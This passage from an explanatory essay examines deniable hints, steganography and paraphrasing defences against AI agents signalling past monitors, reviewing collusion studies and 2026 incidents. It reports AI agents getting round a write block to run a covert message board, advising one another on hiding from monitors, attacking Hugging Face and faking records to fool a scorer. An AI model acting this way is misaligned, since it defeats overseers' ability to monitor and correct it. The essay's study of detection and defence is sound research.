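Lower courts have also used context to limit the protection Bronston won. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived guide for prosecutors, cites a case in which repeated questions at an earlier trial had given the defendant enough notice of what the questioner wanted to know.

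### Does a hint become common knowledge?

Pinker and colleagues think that open speech creates common knowledge and a hint does not. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In their example, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings, and she declines. Both know that she has turned down a sexual advance. But, as Monaco explains the argument, Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she was too naive to notice the advance, and Harry can wonder whether Sally thinks he missed the point of her refusal. If Harry had propositioned her openly, neither could have had these doubts.

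Camp doubts that hints and open statements differ so sharply. Even an open offer relies partly on context, and some hints are too obvious to deny. In Monaco's example, someone at dinner who asks whether you can reach the salt could hardly deny asking you to pass it. Monaco therefore defends only the weaker claim that people generally see hints as deniable and open statements as certain.

A deeper disagreement is over whether a message can be common knowledge and still be deniable. Berstler thinks it can. For example, a colleague with holes in his sweater can see that others have noticed them, and they can see that he knows this, and so on, but nobody mentions the holes. On this view, hinting lets everyone avoid acknowledging the message, even if they are all certain of it.

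The falling estimates from Lee and Pinker's students give some support to the common-knowledge theory, but the students were imagining a driver and an officer who had never met. Colleagues who have shared an open secret for years might be much surer of what the others know.

### When the listener needs an excuse

A listener who acts on a private message may need deniability too. The American businesswoman Martha Stewart sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news about it became public. She said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, she had made this agreement up.

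*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) uses the case to introduce a mathematical model of the listener's problem. An outside observer sees public news, a sender's message and the listener's action. The message reveals nothing on its own, but the listener knows how it relates to the news and can learn something from the two together. Her action is deniable if she could have justified it from the news alone, given some preferences that the observer can't rule out.

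Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall. Gloomy news precedes 75% of falls and 25% of rises, and cheerful news precedes the rest. An investor gains $100 if she trades in the right direction, loses $200 if she trades in the wrong one, and gets nothing if she stays out. Without news, she should stay out. After gloomy news, a fall is 75% likely, so she sells and gains $25 on average. After cheerful news, she buys and gains the same amount on average.

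In this example, if a secret message always revealed which way the price will move, the trader would sometimes buy after gloomy news or sell after cheerful news, which she couldn't justify from the news. A deniable message must never lead her to do this. The most informative deniable message makes her certain of the price's direction half the time. The rest of the time it leaves her with even odds, so she doesn't trade.

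| What the investor has | Average gain | How often she trades against the news |
|---|---|---|
| News only | $25 | Never |
| News and a message that keeps her actions deniable | $50 | Never |
| News and a message that reveals everything | $100 | 25% of the time |

She therefore gains only half of what she could have without deniability, though she still does better than with the news alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that this kind of limit applies only when the news becomes steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as outcomes improve. If the news mainly makes a middling outcome more likely, one investor with reasonable preferences might buy and another might sell, so the listener can justify any action.

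An observer who knows the listener's public information can therefore learn most from an action that goes against it. However, the model treats each action separately. With the deniable message, the investor in the example never makes a losing trade, so someone who watched her long enough might become suspicious.

A listener can also have good reasons to want this kind of deniability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could use a whistleblower's report to decide when to intervene, but justify the intervention with information the officer already had. This would protect the whistleblower from retaliation.

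### What changes when the overseer is a machine

An automated monitor follows its operator's rule for when to act, not the social norms that keep Michael and Mark silent. If that rule allows the monitor to flag only explicit statements of wrongdoing, an agent that hints has the same kind of protection as Bronston, however obvious the hint. A more capable monitor wouldn't help unless the operator also changed the rule.

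Burger protected literally true answers because the questioner can ask another question, which a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact can't do. An agent writing to another agent also chooses what to mention, as a fraudster does. Operators therefore have good reason to let monitors consider implied meanings. A monitor that can question an agent might do better, but if it expects the agent to deny signalling whether or not it did so, the monitor should ask for something it can check against other records.

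Once the rule covers implied meanings, doubt about what the agent meant protects it, and Dinges and Zakkou's account becomes the most useful. An operator might let a monitor request a human review when it is 60% sure of misconduct, but suspend an agent only when it is 95% sure. If the monitor is 80% sure about a hint, the hint is deniable enough to avoid suspension but not review. Rereading the message may not resolve the monitor's doubt. Evidence about this particular agent, such as its instructions, could help resolve it, just as knowing the driver would help Peet's officer.

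Social norms may still matter when a monitor passes its alerts to people. A reviewer who would hesitate to accuse a colleague based on an insinuation might also hesitate to accuse an AI agent, particularly if doing so would reflect badly on whoever set up the agent.

These accounts explain why an audience that understands or strongly suspects a message may be unable to act on it. They are therefore much less helpful with private hints, which a monitor may miss altogether. The listener's behaviour might then be the only clue, and it would stand out only if the information the listener was known to have could not justify it.

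## How does an implied message differ from a hidden code?

A private hint and a hidden code can look the same to a monitor, since in both cases the listener learns something from an innocent-looking message that the monitor doesn't. But if a code depends only on the wording, an overseer can remove it by rephrasing the message, without spoiling what the message says. A hint is harder to remove because it depends on what the message says.

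Steganography hides the existence of a secret message, while encryption makes a message unreadable but still lets anyone watching see that it was sent.

### The prisoners and the warden

Researchers usually explain steganography with a story that Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They are allowed to write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them at the first sign of a hidden message. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the story to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to make sure the other's equipment couldn't secretly send the locations along with the permitted data.

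Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden knows the prisoners' method but not the secret key they share. For each letter, he has to decide whether Alice wrote it innocently or hid something in it, so what matters is how often that letter would turn up in either case. Cachin measures the difference by relative entropy:

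D = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of letter x if Alice is writing innocently, Q(x) is its probability if she is hiding something, and the sum runs over all possible letters. D is measured in bits and is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose the warden can judge letters only by their length. If 50% of Alice's innocent letters are long and 60% of her letters with a hidden message are, D is about 0.03 bits, and a long letter is weak evidence against her. If both figures are 50%, D is zero and the warden can learn nothing from a letter's length.

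From this, Cachin derives a limit on how well any warden can do. If he falsely accuses Alice over a share α of her innocent letters and misses a share β of those with a hidden message, then:

α log₂[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α)/β] ≤ D

Suppose D is 0.1 bits. A warden who never makes a false accusation must miss at least 2^(−0.1), or 93%, of the guilty letters. If he accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, he can catch just under 10%. Denamganaï states a similar limit for AUROC, which can be at most ½ + √(D/2) with D in natural units instead of bits, or about 0.69 in this example.

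A scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero. Every possible letter is then equally likely with or without a hidden message, so a rule that flags 5% of letters without one will also flag 5% of letters with one. The AUROC is 0.5, however capable the monitor is.

Reading more letters helps the warden only if the scheme is imperfect, because a D of zero per letter still adds up to zero over 100 letters. If D is 0.1 bits per letter, it adds up to 10 bits over 100 independent letters. The limit then no longer rules out a warden who never makes a false accusation and misses Alice only about one time in a thousand.

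### How far the guarantee reaches

Whether a message can be perfectly hidden depends on what innocent messages look like. Cachin points out that an encrypted string is perfectly hidden among random strings, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. Ordinary prose is much harder to imitate, and for a long time nobody could say exactly how probable an innocent letter was.

Language models changed how messages can be hidden in text, because a model assigns an exact probability to every word it might write next. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways of hiding messages in text. It compares six language-model schemes that have security proofs, and four of them leave the probabilities of the text unchanged at every step.

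An agent can't necessarily use these schemes by itself, because they need a shared secret and precise control over how the model picks its words, which an agent that only writes messages doesn't normally have. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues found in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) that GPT-4 couldn't encrypt text with a shared key unaided and could only sometimes imitate its own word probabilities. Newer models may do better. Software tools could also make up for some of what a model can't do, so Motwani and colleagues suggest restricting the tools that agents can use. A code that agents improvise without such help will probably leave some statistical trace.

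The trace is hard to find in practice because a real monitor knows much less than Cachin's warden. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, observe that a monitor needs innocent examples to learn what innocent reasoning looks like, but nobody can collect them without already being able to recognise hidden messages. Normal reasoning also varies between models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its chain of thought, and it is unclear whether this was a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code.

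Many monitors ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues object that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal, and that odd text may be an accident of training. They propose looking beyond the text to what a message enables its receiver to do. Yan and colleagues found 60 methods for detecting hidden messages in text, but few that use large language models.

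### Changing the words but not the message

A warden can also rewrite the letters, as American postal censors did with telegrams during the Second World War. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The recipient evidently cared which word the sender had used. The censor had kept the news itself, since without it the telegram would have been useless to an honest family.

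Suppose an agent can report any one of four true facts about a project and phrase each in eight ways. Its choice of fact can carry up to two bits (2² = 4), and its choice of phrasing up to three (2³ = 8). Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one that preserves a message's meaning, relies only on that meaning, and has no access to the secret. Such a paraphraser removes the three bits in the phrasing but leaves the two bits in the choice of fact, which are enough to identify one of four plans.

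The general rule is:

I(Y; Π(Z) | X) ≤ H(M | X)

A paraphrase of a message can reveal no more about a secret than the entropy of the message's meaning, which measures how unpredictable the speaker's choice of what to say is, given the context that everyone can see. Motwani and colleagues proved an equivalent limit. This is only an upper limit, but an ideal paraphrase keeps everything the meaning revealed about the secret, because readers can still work out the meaning.

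This is why paraphrasing fails against implicature. If a censor reworded the driver's suggestion that it might be best to "take care of it here" as "perhaps we could settle this now", the officer would reason exactly as before.

Hints that depend on an odd turn of phrase are an exception. In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that a singer produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely to the score of a song. The wording implies that she sang badly, so a censor who changed it to "she sang the song" would remove the insult.

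To remove most hints, the censor would have to change what the message says. Anderson thinks an active warden can completely block a hidden channel if the warden understands the communication at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden information can be cleanly separated from the visible information. A hint can't be cleanly separated, because the listener infers it from the visible message. Motwani and colleagues say that changing the content can damage the agents' work and leave them with conflicting records of what has happened. If an agent's choice of what to mention depends on events the monitor can't see, the monitor can't tell whether the choice is a signal.

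The formula suggests another defence: giving agents less choice about what to say. If they have to fill in a form with fixed fields, the entropy of the meaning falls, and there is less room for both codes and hints. However, they also can't report anything that the form's designer didn't foresee.

### Can a hint be perfectly secure?

Cachin's definition covers any difference between guilty and innocent messages, including differences in content, so it also applies to hints. A public hint can't be perfectly secure and still work. If innocent drivers talked of settling things on the spot as often as drivers who wanted to offer a bribe, neither a corrupt officer nor an honest one could learn anything about a driver's intent from the remark.

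A perfectly secure code gives an informed monitor no grounds for suspicion, whereas a public hint always gives some, even if they are too weak to act on.

Private hints can come much closer to this. If the listener knows from an earlier arrangement that a certain remark matters, the speaker can wait to make it until it would be natural. The monitor then sees a sensible, well-timed comment.

### How well paraphrasing has worked

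The early experiments tested codes that researchers had built or trained into models. Denamganaï reports that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt found in 2023 that paraphrasing limited their schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, enough to pick one of eight options in roughly 170 words. In 2025 Yohan Mathew and colleagues optimised one-bit signals against paraphrasers, and receivers still read them correctly more than 90% of the time on a set of maths problems. Survival alone doesn't show that the meaning carried the signal, because real paraphrasers can leave some features of the wording unchanged.

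In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could develop their own code while a monitor checked every message. One agent, working for a security company, knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It summarised a public report that had no bearing on the answer. A customer's agent read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both agents then learned whether the choice was right and started another round.

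Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents started without a code, and the receiver never saw the correct answer after a wrong guess. Their accuracy still rose from 25%, which was chance, to 98.8% after 60 rounds. The monitor approved all their final summaries.

Results for the other senders varied widely, although the receiver and the monitor were always Sol. Messages that the monitor rejected counted as failures:

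| Sender | Correct at the end | Final messages the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Luna and Sonnet both did badly. The monitor passed nearly all of Luna's messages, but the receiver learned nothing from them. The monitor blocked nine in ten of Sonnet's messages. Opus communicated successfully in three of its ten games, and in one of these its code was so easy to read that a receiver with no memory of the game still got 13 of 16 answers right.

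Sol's signals were private in that reading them depended on memory of earlier rounds. When Dineen and colleagues removed the receiver's memory, its accuracy on the same messages fell to 26.2%. The monitor also lacked this memory, since it judged each summary without any history. A monitor with memory might have done better, because the receiver needed only the last eight rounds to answer 95.6% of the final questions correctly.

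In a simpler version of the game, the sender picked one of four ready-made sentences. Dineen and colleagues used the final messages and the true answers to work out which sentence went with which answer. With this key, they decoded messages from the fourth round better than the receiver had at the time. Investigators who know what an agent was supposed to keep secret could therefore search old logs for a pattern, even if nobody had managed to use it yet.

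Paraphrasing disrupted Sol's established codes but didn't prevent new ones. When another Sol agent rewrote the final messages of the ten games, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. When it rewrote every message from the start in three new games, the agents still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy, compared with 100% in matching games without rewriting. Testing a paraphraser only after agents have settled on a code can therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

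It's not clear whether the wording or the meaning carried the signals that survived paraphrasing. The paraphraser sometimes altered facts, for instance by saying that logs were under active review when the original said they were available. The original kept to the report and the rewrite preserved the original's facts in only 28 of the 160 final messages. The receiver answered correctly for all 28 before the rewriting and for 12 afterwards, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

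### Signals between copies of the same model

Dineen's agents had 60 rounds to learn from each other. Two copies of one model may not need practice, because they tend to make the same choices. Motwani and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Two copies of GPT-4 that couldn't communicate settled on the same simple coding scheme about 56% of the time, but on the same complex one only about 16% of the time. In a group test with an overseer, GPT-4 agents passed a hidden message undetected about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that ordinary monitoring would probably contain the risk for now, but that models were improving quickly.

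*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested much newer models on a single-round game. A sender sees two words, learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. A separate copy of the same model, which knows the rules but has no memory of writing the descriptions, reads them and tries to name the target. The 300 word pairs included near-synonyms, abstract words and concrete words, but the type of pair made little difference to most models' scores.

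Each pair of words appears twice, with the target switched the second time, and the models succeed only if the receiver picks the target both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A receiver that always chose the first word would never succeed, so a model can score below chance.

Shirnin and Kudelya first let the senders write anything, and many stated which word was the target. They then told the senders to avoid obvious markers because another model would inspect the descriptions. The inspector was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model that had no information about the game. It was told to flag statements that named the target, instructions to the reader, and phrases whose only obvious purpose was to point to one of the words. Any case it flagged counted as a failure in the final score.

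| Model | No restrictions | Told to avoid obvious markers | After inspection | Share of successes lost to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% | 6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% | 46% |

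The last column compares the two before it. The inspector caught about one in twenty of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes and more than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's.

Some of the low scores have little to do with secrecy. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reasoned for so long about how to hide its signal that it reached its output limit before writing the descriptions, which counted as a failure. It might have scored much higher with a larger limit.

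The high scores, including Gemini's 92%, were measured against an inspector told to behave like a casual reader. Shirnin and Kudelya checked 100 of the inspector's decisions by hand and found that they matched its instructions, but they acknowledge that some of the signals it passed might reasonably count as explicit. A suspicious monitor that knew about the game could have caught many more signals, so the scores don't show how often a model would get past a good inspector.

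A further test suggests that an informed reader could understand many of the signals. Shirnin and Kudelya took 30 word pairs that three of the models had all handled successfully and had each model read descriptions by the other two. The receivers succeeded on between 40% and 83% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best receiver, with 83% for descriptions by gpt-oss-120b and 60% for those by Qwen 3.6 Plus. These signals didn't depend on a secret shared only by two copies of one model. The receivers did better than the inspector partly because they knew there was a signal to look for.

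### Testing the sender and the receiver separately

In all these tests, a failure could be the sender's fault or the receiver's. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. A sender was given an ordinary task, such as offering travel advice, along with a secret message and a rule for encoding it. A receiver had the same rule and tried to recover the message. A conventional program also checked whether the text contained the message. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 texts under six encoding rules.

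The program found 168 messages that the senders had successfully hidden and the receivers had missed. An evaluation that counted only recovered messages would have treated these as failures, although a better receiver could have read them. Recovery can depend heavily on which model receives the text. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

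The weaker receivers often only needed better instructions. On a set of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages under the original instructions but 57 once the researchers explained how to extract them. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. Developers who test a model with a poor receiver may wrongly conclude that the model can't hide messages.

A correct answer can also be misleading. Tailor and colleagues altered 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message in each. Gemini gave the old message in 44 cases and the new one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini gave the new one almost every time, so it wasn't ignoring the text. It may have read most of the message and filled in the rest with a likely word. If so, its score on unaltered texts would overstate how accurately it could pass on something unpredictable, such as a password.

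The senders also hid messages in ways that their instructions hadn't specified. Tailor and colleagues found 706 such texts, 675 of them by Gemini, after adding new checks to their program. The same checks found nothing in 1,500 comparisons with unrelated messages, so coincidence is unlikely. A monitor that searches for a known code could miss a variant of it, so failing to find a message doesn't prove that none is there.

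### Which of these tests measure hints?

The tests by Tailor and colleagues measure only codes. The sender and receiver have an explicit rule, so the receiver doesn't need to consider why anyone would offer that travel advice. The group test by Motwani and colleagues also concerns hidden codes.

Dineen and colleagues also mostly measured codes, although nobody supplied them. The public report was unrelated to the malicious connection, so the receiver couldn't infer the answer from the summary by reasoning about relevance. It had to learn from experience which wording went with which connection. Of the final summaries by Sol and Terra, 228 added no claims to the report and didn't use a particular, easily recognised type of code. The receiver identified the right connection from 220 of these summaries with its memory and from 63 without it, and 63 is close to what guessing would produce.

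*For Your Eyes Only* comes closest to measuring implicature. Some senders relied on the form of the text, while others chose words whose meaning related to the game, and the receiver could work out why they had chosen them. Shirnin and Kudelya didn't count how often each happened. In some successful cases, mostly with weaker models, the receiver's explanation didn't match the sender's plan. The scores therefore combine successes from codes, from something like hints, and perhaps from an unconscious similarity of style.

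Paraphrasing the descriptions before the receiver saw them would help to distinguish signals that depend on form from those that depend on meaning. The first kind should disappear and the second should survive, provided that somebody checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Even then, the receiver would know that every pair of descriptions contained a signal, whereas someone who receives a real hint first has to notice it among many remarks that imply nothing.

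Poor results with codes are also no evidence that a model would miss a hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered few of Gemini's messages because it had trouble extracting a string of symbols from the text. A model can understand a hint without extracting symbols, by using the same knowledge of context it uses to answer indirect questions.

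## What have collusion tests and real incidents shown?

Tests of hidden codes measure whether one agent can get a message to another. A collusion evaluation measures whether agents that can communicate go on to collude. To build one, a researcher needs:

- a task that several agents carry out together
- an interest that all of them should serve, such as the team's total score
- a rival interest that only some of them share
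- a rule for what counts as evidence of collusion, based on what the agents write, what they do, or both

The shared interest has to be precise enough to measure. Otherwise nobody can tell how far the agents have strayed from it.

### How Colosseum works

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on three tasks: allocating software tickets, arranging transfers of hospital patients and scheduling meetings. The agents first talk for several rounds about their skills, preferences and availability. Each agent then makes its choices, and the program awards points. Because the agents choose only once, the researchers can calculate, without rerunning the conversation, what a different choice would have earned.

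A group of agents that colludes is called a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues describe its members as maximising a mixture of two interests:

(1 − λ)F_n + λF_c

Here F_n is the team's score, F_c is the coalition's own goal, and λ runs from 0 for a loyal agent to 1 for one that ignores the team. The agents never see this formula. The researchers instruct some of them to favour the coalition, then judge from their messages and choices how strongly they do so. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "unprompted collusion" for cases where agents favour the coalition without being instructed to.

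Regret measures choices by the gap between what was earned and what could have been. The team's overall regret is how far its total falls short of the best possible total. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members.

Suppose four agents choose software tickets, and A and B form a coalition:

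| Agent | Points earned | Most it could have earned by switching | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The average regret is 0.5 for the coalition and 3 for the others, so the coalition's advantage is 2.5. The team earned 25 points. If the best possible total was 32 and the worst was 4, the team's overall regret is 7 out of 28, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

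In this example, A and B may have talked C out of a better ticket. But suppose A and B had instead claimed the two best tickets, and C and D had chosen the best of the rest. If two agents can't share a ticket, no agent could then have gained by switching alone, so every agent's regret would be zero, and so would the coalition's advantage. The measure is therefore better at finding coalitions that mislead others than coalitions that take the best options for themselves.

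Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. They averaged its ratings over three versions of its instructions and checked them against human ratings.

### What happened when two agents could talk privately

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel in addition to the public one, and compared them with agents that had only the public channel. They tested 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. Some pairs had only the ordinary instructions to help the team, while others were told to maximise their joint reward.

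| Change compared with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that pairs with ordinary instructions often colluded without the judge noticing. The counts are weak evidence for this. If a private channel made no difference, about half of the 19 models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. Fifteen or more would do so only about one time in a hundred.

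A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, which can help them even if neither is disloyal. In a sample message from a pair with ordinary instructions, one agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone could read would help separate the two effects.

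In one sample from Colosseum, two agents were told to favour themselves, and one openly proposed steering the others towards the heavy work so that the pair could avoid it. They had no need to hint, because the rest of the team could not read their private channel. Colosseum therefore shows little about deniable signalling.

Vaguer wording didn't necessarily make the judge less suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wordier and less direct than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet Claude's judge score rose with the private channel while Gemini's didn't change. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

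### When talk and action diverge

Nakamura and colleagues call collusion direct if it appears in both the agents' words and their choices. If agents plan to collude but then choose as loyal agents would, they call it collusion on paper. Collusion is hidden if the coalition gains although its conversation looks innocent. A successful hint would be classed as hidden collusion, but so would gains from ordinary teamwork or luck.

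The models whose conversations looked most collusive weren't the ones whose coalitions gained most. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the judge's collusion score and the coalition's advantage was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to favour the pair. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

One reason for the mismatch is that colluding can be difficult. In the software task, some coalitions tried to win over the other agents by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, this left them with more than two and a half times as much regret as coalitions that didn't try, because the members all converged on the same ticket.

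A coalition's power also affected how well it could serve itself. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared resources, and others consisted only of departments. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to serve themselves without reducing the team's total. Those with the resource agent succeeded, with a regret of 0.02 to 0.08, while coalitions of departments had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32. The team's overall regret stayed close to normal in both cases, so an operator who watched only the total wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

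Auditing the private channel and independently checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion. However, the researchers always knew which agents might be in a coalition, which real operators usually won't know.

### The message board on a German wiki

The most striking cases of 2026 were not designed as collusion tests. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which independent researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a German wiki. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade.

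The agents were searching the web for answers to timed questions. OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet, but they found a way around this. Their first successful post, on 24 May, listed useful links. In mid-June they began writing to one another directly, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site, though there was some activity on two days in July.

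The investigators call this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers didn't intend. It differs from the collusion in Colosseum, where a few agents work against their team. The agents on the wiki were all trying to do well on their assigned task, and their overseer objected to their methods.

The agents almost certainly belonged to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company confirmed the incident after Reuters revealed it, and called it an instance of misalignment. This confirmation matters because people can pose as agents or steer them. Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous when its users seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li used the timing of posts to classify 15.3% of active agents as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced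 by humans, and concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories.

Other details of the wiki incident are less certain. The investigators could read the posts but not the agents' chains of thought, so they had limited evidence about motives. They also didn't know whether the task was part of training or testing, and they inferred from the timing that OpenAI had intervened. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names that agents chose for themselves, but one agent could have used several.

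Volunteers soon reported finding more sites. By 10 September, they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most had only a handful of posts, and many of the finds had not been independently confirmed. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

The agents wrote openly, asking for help and sharing answers on public pages, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. But Nolan reports that some posts gave advice on concealing behaviour from human monitors, and that an agent directed the others to a backup when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages. Some agents also impersonated moderators. These measures protected the message board and obscured who was writing, but they didn't disguise what the messages meant. The agents went undetected for weeks because nobody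 was looking where they wrote.

### The Hugging Face incident

A second group of OpenAI agents, probably unconnected with the wiki, cooperated on a larger scale in July. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how to fool the program that scored their test.

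One agent described the board in its chain of thought as a "covert mailbox among agents". The messages were terse but literal. Agents asked for help, offered notes and assigned work. They also developed some jargon, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer obtained by cheating and feared that the scorer would disqualify it.

Agents often seemed to understand messages that METR thought too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, they had the private background that a private hint requires, without having arranged it. A monitor could misunderstand such a message even though no agent had tried to hide its meaning.

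The agents did try to deceive one overseer, the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records of their actions to check for cheating. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with these records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not a person. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. This suggests that agents will try to deceive a monitor they expect to penalise them, though here they did so by falsifying evidence rather than by hinting.

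METR could have missed subtler signals. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

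### Does new slang show concealment?

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a simulation in which agents share an environment for weeks instead of completing a single short task. In the second season, published in September 2026, the company ran eight worlds for up to 16 days, and the agents developed expressions that human observers found hard to follow.

Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that agents running on an Anthropic model called an independent reviewer "cold hands". Mistral's agents warned one another that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them on their past behaviour. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

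TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish blog's summary of the company's findings, gives the share of messages that observers couldn't understand in each world:

| Model | Messages observers couldn't understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Up to about 55% |
| GPT | About 50% |
| Claude | More than 40% |
| DeepSeek | About 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | Less than 5% |

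These figures matter to anyone who relies on reading agents' messages, but they don't show why the agents wrote that way. Doctors and sailors also use language that outsiders can't follow, usually to save time. A phrase can also be common without being obscure. Mistral's agents often used the line about the ledger, yet observers understood nearly everything they wrote.

A much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), offers more evidence that slang is mostly a convenience. It tracks names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, simple grid worlds and a public social network. Few names caught on, but shorter ones did so more often in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. One would expect this if agents wanted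 brief labels for things they often discussed.

After the agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, they introduced a burst of new names. They may have wanted to hide what they were doing, or they may just have needed names for a new project.

Emergence's researchers reported concealment by their agents. *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage by 华尔街见闻, says that after the company staged events such as phishing attacks, the agents developed hard-to-understand language and tried to hide their activities. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) mentions episodes of deliberate deception. But agents can develop slang and hide some activities without using the slang to hide anything.

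The evidence for concealment would be stronger if agents used more slang when they believed someone was watching, used it mainly for forbidden subjects, or gave false explanations when asked what a term meant. Without such evidence, convenience is the simpler explanation for the slang.

Slang can weaken monitoring whatever its purpose. In the larger study's follow-up experiments, separate groups of agents settled on different names for the same sort of object, so learning one group's vocabulary wouldn't necessarily help a monitor understand another's. But a monitor that keeps a group's whole history could look up how the agents first used a term, when its meaning was probably clearer.

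### Why was so little of the collusion disguised?

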